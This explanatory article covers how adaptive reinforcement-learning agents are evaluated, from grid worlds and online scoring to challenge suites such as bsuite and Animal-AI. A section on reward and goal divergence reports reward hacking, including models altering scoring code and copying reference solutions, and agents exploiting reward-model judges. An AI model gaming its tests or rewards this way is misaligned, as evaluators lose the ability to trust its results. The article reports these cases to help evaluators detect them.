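# Challenge Suites and Online Evaluation for Assessing Adaptive Agents

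## What it means to assess an adaptive agent

An adaptive agent acts in an environment and changes its behaviour in response to what it experiences. Examples include a robot arm that finds a workable grip after two failed attempts and a coding assistant that gets faster in a repository it has worked in before. Assessing such an agent means finding out how it copes with conditions it has not met, which is harder than finding out how well it does the job it trained for. Most of the vocabulary for this kind of assessment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success.

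### A small grid world

In a simple example, a program moves around a five-by-five grid in which a few squares are walls. It starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a goal square in the top-right corner, eight moves away by the shortest route. The program is the agent, and the environment is everything it interacts with: the squares, the walls, the goal and the rules of movement. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the whole grid with its position and the goal marked, and picks an action: up, down, left or right. The environment carries out the move, leaving the agent where it is if it walks into a wall, and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step.

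An episode is one run from the start square to the goal. A reset then puts the agent back on the start square and restores the grid to its original condition, though the agent's own memory may survive. Designers often add a cutoff, which sends a stuck agent back to the start after a set number of steps. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) tried cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps on a standard problem in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The short cutoffs made the same algorithm look better and steadier because they cut its worst episodes short.

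The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. With the rewards above, any agent that reaches the goal earns a return of 1, whether it took eight moves or eight hundred. To make speed count, researchers discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

where T is the number of steps in the episode. Only the last reward in the grid differs from zero, so the return is simply $\gamma^{T-1}$. With γ at 0.99, the eight-move route earns 0.93, a wander of forty moves earns 0.68, and 200 moves earn 0.14.

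A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, based on what the agent observes. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine the rule. Some policies take in only the latest observation, while others take in the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. With the whole history as input, a policy can respond differently to the same latest observation even when its weights haven't changed.

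A tester can alter the grid, for example by moving the goal, shifting a wall, making the floor slippery so that one move in ten goes astray, or swapping the controls so that "left" moves the agent right. Each altered version is an environment variation.

### Three things called adaptation

Suppose a tester moves the goal to the top-left corner after training, and the agent still reaches it. People would ordinarily say the agent has adapted. Researchers use the same word for three different explanations of that success, and each needs its own evidence.

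The agent may have learned a policy general enough to cover the new case. If the observation shows the goal, and the policy amounts to "head for the goal and go round walls", the agent can handle a moved goal without further learning. This is called zero-shot generalisation. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define it using environments with many versions, each determined by a seed or a list of parameters. The agent trains on one set of versions and is tested on another, with no extra training on the test versions and no data from them beforehand. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol trains agents on 200 levels and tests them on the full range.

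The evidence for zero-shot generalisation is the agent's return on versions absent from training, together with a clear account of how those versions differ from the training ones. Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the return on training versions minus the return on test versions. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement, because an agent moving at random has a gap of about zero.

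If the observation leaves out the goal, no fixed rule from squares to moves can be efficient for every possible goal position. The agent has to search, and in the next episode it should walk straight to where it found the goal last time. It can do that with unchanged weights if its policy takes the history as input. According to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, a setting in Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks, omits the goal position from the observation, so the agent has to find it by trial and error. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that use their history to solve new tasks with unchanged weights, and reports the hypothesis that their networks run something like a reinforcement-learning algorithm internally as they process that history.

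Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the contrast with ordinary learning as

$$\pi_{\theta}(a \mid o, C),\ \ \theta \text{ unchanged} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid o),\ \ \theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau)$$

On the left, the weights θ stay fixed, and the action depends on the observation o and a context C, which is whatever record of past interaction the model receives as input. On the right, a training step of size α changes the weights to reduce an error measure $\mathcal{L}$ on the recorded experience τ.

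Success on held-out tasks (tasks used only for testing) does not show that an agent adapts through context, since a policy might do well while ignoring its history. Run and Ding propose a sharper test that keeps the observation constant and changes the history. In the grid with the invisible goal, one would place the agent on the middle square twice, first with a record of finding the goal at the top left and then with a record of finding it at the bottom right. The agent should choose a different move each time, and each move should be the better one given the record. The second condition is needed because a garbled history can also change behaviour.

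For agents built on language models, much of the record is stored outside the model in the harness, which is the software that passes the model its observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats both the harness and the model's parameters as places where capability can accumulate. In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), all systems work through the same fixed sequence of tasks with frozen parameters, but reusable harness state carries over from task to task. Freezing the parameters therefore does not guarantee that a system starts each task fresh, so anyone who claims that an agent did not learn during a test has to state what it could retain.

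The remaining possibility is that the system keeps training. It adjusts its weights after each episode or batch of episodes, storing the new goal position in them. Evaluators can test this by comparing the system with a copy that runs the same tasks in the same order, with weight updates switched off and everything else, including memory, unchanged. They also need to retest the updated system on older tasks, because an update that helps with one task can damage performance on another.

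*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this comparison, but without the return visits. The researchers gave a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The tasks in each environment arrived one at a time, in five different orders, and the researchers scored 16 attempts at each task before the agent could learn from it. Without adaptation, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Updating its weights raised this to 37.0%, replaying past attempts in its context raised it to 49.4%, and doing both raised it to 51.6%.

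Those weight updates used GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at a task and strengthens the ones that scored above average. With a different update rule, which trains the model towards what it would have done with helpful hints, the model scored 27.1%, slightly worse than with no adaptation. Weight updates are therefore poor evidence that a system adapts usefully.

The advantage of context over weight updates is probably less general than it looks. The 49.4% comes from the best of four ways of choosing which attempts to replay (the worst gave 43.5%), and on the longest stream, 44 database tasks, GRPO alone slightly outperformed the best context policy. On the database tasks, the context-only agents also increasingly submitted answers without first running any exploratory queries, a change that success rates alone would not have revealed. Adding GRPO largely restored the querying.

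*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from Berkeley, tested eight methods for updating prompts, weights or memory under one protocol and found that their strengths depended on what changed in the world. One method that rewrites the prompt improved by almost 40% on financial questions, then fell nearly back to its starting accuracy when it moved on to biology. The study concludes that continual learning is not a single capability. This seems right, and it means that a good result on one kind of change should not count as evidence about another.

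The boundaries between these senses are not airtight. Kirk and colleagues allow a zero-shot policy to have memory, so it may adapt through context inside its single test episode and still count as zero-shot. A tester often cares less about the mechanism than about whether experience helped at all, and for that question Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, offer a simple measure. They run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated state and once starting fresh every time, and call the difference in reward the gain:

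$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

The subtraction is needed because a strong system can earn high rewards without learning anything. A positive gain shows that experience helped, but not whether it helped through notes, context or weights.

### What is tested and when it is scored

Training reward is the reward an agent collects on the tasks it trains on, usually plotted as a curve over training. It requires no separate evaluation, but it does not measure performance on other tasks. Other assessment methods differ in whether the agent's weights may change and when the agent is scored.

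In a frozen evaluation, the weights stay fixed during the test, though the agent may still adapt through what it observes and remembers. In the simplest kind, which Patterson and colleagues call offline returns, the tester pauses training, runs the current policy several times, and averages the results. In an online evaluation, the tester scores the agent on the same interaction in which it learns or adapts, with no separate test phase.

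A maze experiment by Patterson and colleagues illustrates the difference numerically. The maze was similar to the grid above but larger, with the same reward of 1 at the goal and the same γ of 0.99. Their agent first reached the goal in just under 200 steps, then took so long in its second episode that the return was practically zero. By the end it was reaching the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of about 0.85. A frozen test at that point would give a return close to 0.85, while the average over the whole run, including the early episodes, was 0.827. The two figures are close only because the agent spent most of the run near its best, and they would differ more in a shorter run.

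Patterson and colleagues stress that the two kinds of score pose different problems to the agent. Under online scoring, the agent has to balance exploration against collecting reward. If only the final policy counts, exploration doesn't lower the score, and an agent that spends its first thousand steps exploring the whole environment may score highest. For measuring online performance, they also prefer a fixed number of steps to a fixed number of episodes, because an agent that takes 9,999 steps to finish its first episode and then performs perfectly looks like a fast learner on a plot that counts episodes.

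On a single training task, the online score and the training reward can be the same numbers, but they are used to make different claims. Online evaluation tests the learning process itself, with the tasks and budget set in advance and early mistakes counted. It can also be used on agents whose weights are frozen. Mirtaheri and colleagues, for example, scored their context-only agents as the agents went along.

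A challenge suite is a fixed collection of test environments, each built to probe a stated ability or kind of change. The suite determines what the agent faces, but not when it is scored. Meta-World uses a separate test phase. For its ML10 setting, the Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* page prescribes five held-out tasks with 40 unseen goal positions each, and the agent practises on each combination before three scored episodes. The score is explicitly the success rate, not the reward collected in training. The same test works for agents that use the practice episodes through memory and for those that update their weights. Continual Learning Bench has no practice phase and scores every problem in its sequences, including the first.

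| What the agent faces | Scored in a separate test phase | Scored while it learns or adapts |
|---|---|---|
| One familiar environment | Patterson and colleagues, offline return: pause training and run the current policy in the same maze | Patterson and colleagues, online return: average over the whole learning curve in the maze |
| A challenge suite | Farama Foundation, Meta-World ML10: practise on a held-out task, then three scored episodes | Asawa and colleagues, Continual Learning Bench: six domains with hidden regularities, every problem scored |

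Someone building a test has to choose both which tasks to include and when to score the agent. If a suite scores only the episodes after practice, an agent gets no credit for needing less practice than the rules allow. An online score from one maze is no evidence of how the agent would perform in another.

People who test web agents, programs that operate websites on a user's behalf, use "online evaluation" in a different sense. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for tests on live websites rather than cached copies, and its own test has 300 tasks on 136 sites. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides web-agent benchmarks into offline and online the same way. "Online" in this sense describes where the tasks are, and an agent could complete all 300 without remembering anything from one to the next. For adaptive agents, the word refers to when the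 agent is scored, so the evaluation can run in a simulator with no network connection.

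## Why training reward cannot settle the question

A reward curve that climbs during training and levels off near the maximum is unreliable evidence of general ability, because reward can rise without any gain in the ability a tester cares about. Reward can also fall while that ability improves.

### Overfitting to the training environments

An agent that trains on a few environments can earn a high reward by learning facts that are true only in those environments. In the five-by-five grid with fixed walls and a fixed goal, an agent that has memorised a list of eight moves earns 0.93, the same reward that an agent with a general ability to find routes would earn.

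Designers, like agents, can overfit to a test environment. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) describes environment overfitting, in which a learning algorithm fits its test environment so closely that it performs poorly in other environments it was meant for. In the paper's extreme example, a program for Mountain Car, the car-in-a-valley problem from the previous section, contains the best policy from the start. Although it learns nothing, it outscores every program that has to learn. Milder cases arise without any intent to cheat. A designer with a simulator can try any number of learning rates and state representations, and each trial adds to the designer's knowledge of the test environment. Testing on new episodes does not prevent this, because they come from the same environment.

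Specialisation can be appropriate. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, where a designer tailors an algorithm to the whole range of environments it is meant for, from overfitting, where the tailoring improves evaluation results but worsens performance across that range. A robot that will only ever work in one warehouse may reasonably depend on its layout. A tester therefore has to state the intended range before calling an algorithm overfitted.

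Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) later measured the problem in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates each level from a seed, so the researchers could control how many different levels an agent trained on. They trained agents on sets ranging from 100 levels to a practically unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each, then tested them on new levels with no further learning. They ran each experiment five times with each of two neural networks, one small and one larger.

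| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Ranking the small-network agents by training success nearly reverses their ranking on new levels. Anyone choosing by training reward would have picked the agent trained on 100 levels, which had the best training score but the worst score on new levels, where it failed a third of the time. Training scores also understate the difference between the networks. With 500 training levels, they differ by about one point in training and by almost ten on new levels.

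Agents also did worse on new levels in two environments besides the original CoinRun. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92.1% of those levels and 68.1% of new ones. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels averaged a score of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. In all these experiments, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, which is about the mildest change a tester can make.

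Language-model agents start reinforcement learning with broad abilities from earlier training, so specialising in one environment can damage their performance in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B in one text environment at a time and tested them in others. Training in ALFWorld, a simulated household, raised success there from 25.8% to 73.0%, while success in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 34.4% to 15.2% (another table in the paper gives 10.8%).

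That drop probably overstates the usual damage. The model had learned WebShop just before, in only 20 training steps, and such a recent skill may be easy to overwrite. Liu and colleagues also trained a model that had first imitated recorded attempts at ALFWorld, WebShop and a simulated laboratory. That model gained even more from ALFWorld training (60.6 points), but its WebShop success fell only from 38.3% to 30.5%.

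Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar study with Qwen2.5 models in five environments and found that losses were the exception. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained 15 to 65 points in the environment it trained in and an average of 3.4 points in the others. Training in ALFWorld raised its WebShop score from 28.6% to 34.3%, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found for the same pair of environments. The clearest loss came from training in BabyAI, a grid world, which raised the BabyAI score from 67.0% to 88.8% but cut the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the agent came to depend on the list.

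The two studies used different models and starting points, so their disagreement over ALFWorld and WebShop is not a contradiction. It shows that a large gain in the training environment doesn't even determine whether performance rises or falls in other environments. Both studies measured that gain on separate test tasks within the training environment, which is already a stricter check than the training curve.

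### A yardstick that moves

Many training programs use a curriculum, which changes the mix of tasks as the agent learns, usually from easy to hard. Training reward is an average over the agent's current tasks, so it changes with the mix.

Take an agent that succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If h is the share of hard tasks, then

$$\text{training success} = 0.9(1-h) + 0.2h = 0.9 - 0.7h$$

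With 10% hard tasks, the agent succeeds 83% of the time. When the curriculum raises the hard share to 70%, its success falls to 41%, although its policy hasn't changed. The same shift can hide real progress. If the agent doubles its success on hard tasks from 20% to 40% while the share rises, its training success still falls from 83% to 55%. On a fixed mix of half easy and half hard tasks, its success would have risen from 55% to 65%. Conversely, a curriculum that dropped the hard tasks would raise training success even if the agent had learned nothing.

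Some curricula hold the success rate constant on purpose. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter code model to build and repair web pages. After each round they adjusted the difficulty d of each environment:

$$d_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(d_t + \beta\,(\text{acc}_t - \tau),\; 0,\; D\big)$$

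Here acc is the agent's latest success rate, τ is a target of about 0.5, β sets the size of the adjustment, and the clip keeps the difficulty between 0 and its maximum D. With β at 2, six successes in eight attempts raise the difficulty by half a level, and two in eight lower it by the same amount. The target is about 50% because the training method, GRPO, provides no training signal when every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails.

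If adjusting the difficulty works as intended, the agent's success rate stays near 50% as it improves, until the difficulty reaches its maximum. The difficulty level is then a better sign of progress than the reward. Its reliability depends on the difficulty scale, which Choubey and colleagues set by measuring how often the untrained model passed at each level.

In the documentation of Syllabus, a software library for curriculum learning, Ryan Sullivan and colleagues say that training returns are not a good measure in this setting. They recommend testing periodically on uniformly sampled tasks, ideally held-out ones. They also warn of a coding mistake that reintroduces bias: running many environments in parallel and keeping the first ten episodes to finish. This collects too many short episodes, which are likely to have low returns.

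*T1* (2026) uses a fixed test to track an agent that works through a computer's command line. Every ten training steps, the researchers tested the agent on the same 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark they kept out of training. Its score rose from 49.4% at the start of reinforcement learning to a peak of 64.0% at step 110. Because the tasks stayed the same, a change in the task mix cannot explain the rise. The exact peak is less reliable, since it is the highest of at least eleven noisy scores. Between steps 20 and 60, the scores ranged from 55.1% to 57.3%, about as much as they would vary if one version of the agent repeated the test.

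In self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, the opponent changes rather than the task. Two equal players in a fair game without draws each win half the time, whether they are beginners or champions. The Elo system, which rates chess players, makes this explicit:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The probability that one player beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$. If two equally rated players both improve by 1,000 points, that probability stays at one half and the reward curve stays flat. Beating last week's copy is some evidence of progress, but if strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the new agent may lose to an even older copy. Tests for such agents therefore need opponents from outside the current round of training.

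### When the reward and the goal come apart

A fixed and varied set of tasks still won't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the agent's designers didn't intend. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to keep circling through the same three targets instead of finishing the race. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models working on software tasks had altered scoring code and copied reference solutions.

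This is hard to rule out by designing the reward more carefully. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if an agent can adopt any policy, some change of policy will raise a substitute reward while lowering the true one. The exceptions are a substitute that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the trivial case in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem proves only that such a change exists, and training may not find it.

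Designers also deliberately depart from the true goal to make learning easier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards for training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The first gave credit only for an answer that matched the reference exactly, the second gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third added a minimum of 0.1 for any wrong answer in the correct format.

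At the first measurement, all three versions matched the reference between 4.5% and 4.8% of the time, but their rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. In the longest set of runs, the version with the 0.1 minimum reached the highest training reward, 0.358, against 0.216 for exact matching. It also had the lowest peak rate of exact answers during training, 20.5% against 21.6%. The difference in exact answers is too small to mean much, but the difference in reward is large and did not come from more correct answers.

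In this study, rewarding the agent only for the desired result, an exact match, worked worse than the other two rewards. After up to 180 training steps, it gave the lowest exact-match score on the evaluation questions with all three random seeds, averaging 27.1% against 30.5% and 30.7%. The researchers suspect that exact matches were so rare at first that most groups of attempts all scored zero, which left GRPO nothing to learn from, but they didn't record the data that would confirm it. Although three seeds are few, the result is a good reason to choose the training reward and the evaluation measure separately, because an accurate measure may work poorly as a reward, and vice versa.

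The risk grows when another model supplies the reward, because the agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracks two ratings of one such agent, one from the reward model that trained it and one from a common reference judge. Between training steps 320 and 460, the reward model's rating rose from 1,808 to nearly 1,972, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. The paper does not claim that people would also have found the agent's work worse.

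Choubey and colleagues turned this kind of divergence into an alarm. Part of their reward came from model judges, which scored page designs. For each environment they also tracked what they call a canary score, which came from human experts or from a judge that took no part in the reward. Over a set number of training steps, they compared the two trends:

$$Q = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \text{slope}(\text{judge reward}) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \text{slope}(\text{canary score}) \le 0$$

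When Q is 1, the system quarantines the environment, taking it out of training until a person has reviewed it. In the paper's illustration, this happens to an environment in which the agent builds a page from a written brief. The judge reward keeps rising while the canary score stays flat.

The rule is sensible and easy to apply, but as written it misses some cases. If the canary score is flat but noisy, its measured slope will be slightly positive about half the time, and the alarm will not go off. The alarm will also not go off if the canary score rises slowly while the judge reward rises sharply. Choubey and colleagues finished with no unresolved quarantines, but they did not remove the rule in any of their seven experiments to see what it had prevented.

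They also used a simpler check that is worth copying, which measured how much reward an agent could earn without solving the task. They had set a limit of 0.4, and three of their seven task families exceeded it. In the worst case, the task was to adapt a desktop page to smaller screens, and an agent could earn 0.48 by leaving the page unchanged because its existing functions still worked.

Even a correct reward can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that stay competent when conditions change but pursue something other than what the reward was for. In their CoinRun training levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random positions, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully,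 but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

If R is the intended reward, R′ is the accidental one, and $\pi^R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ are the policies that maximise them, then the agent's policy π satisfies

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R} \approx \pi^{R'} \ \text{in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{in the test}$$

Training reward cannot reveal the problem because the two policies earn the same amount during training. More levels of the same kind don't help either. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels, about six times as many as in the largest limited set Cobbe and colleagues used for the standard game, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a simple program that always moved right and sometimes jumped collected it in 55.50%. The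 3.6-point difference may come entirely from the agent's greater skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in plain view behind it.

Varying the factor that caused the confusion does help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the original result and reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the test levels.

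Both remedies depend on someone noticing that the coin's position might matter. Other coincidences are easier to overlook. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether it should pursue colour or shape.

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation require different tests. An agent that hacks its reward may keep scoring well on new tasks if the tester uses the same reward, so the tester needs a second measure of success. Goal misgeneralisation lowers the original reward, but only in variations of the environment that remove the misleading coincidence, so the tester has to find one.

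### What an average leaves out

A single average can hide a missing ability even when the tasks and the reward are both sound. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, an agent that solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones has the same 55% average as an agent that solves 55% of each, though the two would be useful for quite different jobs.

Xi and colleagues report an example from SearchQA, a set of questions that the agent answers with a search engine. They trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on easy questions and another on hard ones. The two copies had similar overall scores on the full test, 36.6% for the one trained on easy questions and 35.3% for the one trained on hard questions. But the first did better on easy questions (82.7% versus 72.5%), and the second did better on hard ones (19.4% versus 16.9%).

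Average reward can also rise while an important ability does not improve. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studies agents that have to obtain missing information before they can solve a problem. In two sets of tasks, the agents' reward rose during training while the amount of information their actions obtained levelled off or declined. The researchers attribute this to the agents being poor at updating their beliefs. Because the agents made little use of the answers they received, good questions earned little extra reward, and training did not favour them. A tester who needs an agent that asks useful questions would have to measure the usefulness of its questions directly.

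Sometimes the average omits the ability. Choubey and colleagues combined six measures of web-page quality into an index, which rose from 0.598 to 0.700 on kinds of task the agent hadn't trained on. A separate score for how much the agent's pages differed from one another fell from 0.47 to 0.454. The fall is small, but variety was the only one of the seven success criteria that the agent failed, and the index didn't measure it.

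Whiteson and colleagues point out another weakness of averaging across different environments. The scale of a reward is often arbitrary. Mountain Car usually deducts 1 point per step, but the penalty could just as well be 10. Suppose agent A scores −100 in Mountain Car and 10 in another game, while agent B scores −120 and 40. B has the better average, −40 against −45. If the Mountain Car rewards are multiplied by ten, A has the better average, −495 against −580, even though neither agent behaves differently.

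Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one agent beats the other in the same environment, which removes the dependence on scale. When they pooled variations of three problems, the agent with the highest average was significantly worse by this count than the agent that won the most head-to-head comparisons. However, the count treats narrow and large wins alike.

### Where training reward is enough

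The training curve is still useful. Training produces it anyway, and it shows whether the optimisation is working at all. When the tasks and the reward stay fixed, a low reward is much more informative than a high one. If the curve never rises above the level of a random player, the training has failed, and no held-out test is needed to establish that. Liu and colleagues relied on this kind of signal. Their model's reward stayed near zero in the simulated laboratory even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they first trained it to imitate expert demonstrations.

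Training reward can also stand in for a test when training and deployment conditions match. In the CoinRun experiment with unlimited levels, practically every training level was new to the agent, so each training episode doubled as a test. The small network solved 90.9% of levels in training and 90.0% in the separate test, and the larger one solved 98.1% and 98.3%. Cobbe and colleagues accept the training score as a reasonable proxy here, but they still prefer to train on a fixed set of levels and test on others, because a training setting that speeds up learning on unlimited levels may not improve generalisation. New levels also don't guarantee that the conditions match. CoinRun's generator could supply them indefinitely while always leaving the coin in the same place, so the training score would not show how the agent behaves when the coin is elsewhere.

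The reward that an agent earns while still learning in deployment is an online score rather than a training reward. If a warehouse robot's reward is the number of parcels it delivers, and its owner wants parcels delivered, then its total reward over the first month, early mistakes included, directly measures what the owner wants. This total is a fair measure as long as the reward reflects the owner's goal and the designers haven't tuned the robot on the conditions it will be scored in. Some researchers, however, question whether expected return is the right target for an agent that never stops learning.

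Whiteson and colleagues used reward of this kind to show the value of adaptation. They compared three versions of a learning program that handled the range of possible observation values differently. One discovered the range as it went along, one used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and one received the correct range in advance. For each of three problems, the researchers tuned each version on 25 variations, then ran it once for 70,000 steps in each of 100 others and measured the reward it earned per episode as it learned. The adaptive version clearly beat the fixed one on all three problems and roughly matched the one given the correct range. In a single familiar environment, the designers could have built in the correct range, and adaptation would have brought no advantage.

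## Building a suite of environment variations

A challenge suite can expose failures that don't show up in training reward, but only the kinds its designer thought to look for. The design steps follow a fairly natural order: naming the ability or disturbance to test, building the simplest environment that isolates it, choosing which factors to vary and how far, setting a difficulty scale, fixing the scoring rule, and keeping whole kinds of variation out of training. Five suites released between 2019 and 2022 handle these steps very differently. Their designs are still worth borrowing from, even though the agents they tested are now outdated.

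### Naming the target

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) focuses on disturbances. It lists nine difficulties that keep reinforcement learning out of real machines and services, including late sensor readings, safety limits, scarce data and wear that the agent cannot observe. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, which is organized by ability, with experiments on memory, exploration and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a later reward). *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) has ten categories of test inspired by research on animal cognition, including object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight.

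The target has to be specific enough for a test to show whether an agent met it. "Copes with delay" is too vague, so a better target would be "keeps 90% of its usual return when observations arrive three steps late."

The designer also has to decide whether the suite tests a learning algorithm or a trained agent. In bsuite, the algorithm learns from scratch in each environment, so a high score means it can learn there. Animal-AI tests one trained agent in situations it may never have met. The same variation can do little harm in one kind of test and cause failure in the other. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) varied limb lengths, friction and similar properties of simulated bodies. A policy trained without these changes often failed completely when it met them. When the changes were present throughout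 training, a wider range of them mainly slowed learning.

### The simplest environment that isolates it

Osband and colleagues set five criteria for a good experiment. It should target one key issue, leave out confounding factors, push agents beyond their normal range, come in a series of sizes, and finish within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

Their memory-length experiment shows that a very simple environment can test memory. At the first step of an episode, the agent sees a randomly chosen signal, +1 or −1. After that it sees only a clock. At the last step it must choose the action that matches the signal, and its earlier actions don't affect the reward. Only the episode length varies, from 1 to 100 steps. There is almost nothing to perceive or explore, and an agent that has forgotten the signal can only guess.

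Osband and colleagues ran three learning algorithms on the task. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, whose networks carry nothing over from earlier steps, learned nothing at any length above 1. A2C, which used a recurrent network that passes information from one step to the next, did well up to 30 steps and no better than guessing beyond that. This sharp cutoff is more informative than a pass or a fail. The two failures are as useful as the success, because they are what one would expect if the task requires memory.

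Even this experiment doesn't isolate memory perfectly. The paper's appendix labels it a test of credit assignment, and the cutoff at 30 steps could come from a limit on either memory or credit assignment, since a network able to hold a signal for 50 steps might still fail to learn to do so.

Comparative psychologists have been isolating abilities for longer, and Beyret and colleagues summarise the field's practice in three principles. The animal must already have the basic functions the task relies on, such as moving about and wanting food. It must need the target ability to succeed. The experimenter must remove or control every other route to success, such as the smell of food in a maze. A standard maze for rats has eight arms with food at the ends. A rat that keeps returning to arms it has already explored is probably not using spatial memory.

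Animal-AI recreates such experiments in a small simulated arena with walls, ramps, boxes and coloured spheres that stand for food. The agent is a ball that can roll forwards and backwards and turn, and it sees through one camera. Unlike rats, programs don't start with the basic functions, so Beyret and colleagues supply a practice arena and make simple food retrieval the first of the ten categories. If an agent can't reach food in an empty arena, its failure to find food behind a wall isn't evidence about object permanence.

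Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, ran into this difficulty with language models. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40 Animal-AI tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had already attempted. The models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels and very few in the harder ones, and the children did better at every level. However, the models moved by writing short scripts, such as turning 90 degrees and then going forward ten units, and received only one picture after each script ran. A model that turned around in one script could therefore miss food beside it. The models could also run at most 30 scripts per episode, while the children could act at every moment.

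Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have obscured the reasoning they wanted to measure. The scores therefore reflect the model and the harness together, and several generations of models have appeared since. Newer suites also test models interactively, such as *DeepPHY* (2025), which places models that handle images and text in a set of physics simulators.

A bsuite experiment contains so little that a failure is fairly easy to explain, but success is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on a robot with a camera. An Animal-AI task is closer to what a robot has to do, but a failure is harder to explain because it could come from vision, steering or reasoning.

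### Choosing the factors and their range

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) is a three-dimensional survival game whose 20 tasks share the same reward, physics and controls and differ only in the world the agent is placed in. The reward is the change in the agent's energy, which only eating can raise. To test climbing, a program generates worlds in which the agent has to climb to reach food, and to test bridging, it puts a chasm in the way. The 16 basic tasks have at most one such obstacle each, and the four compositional tasks combine several.

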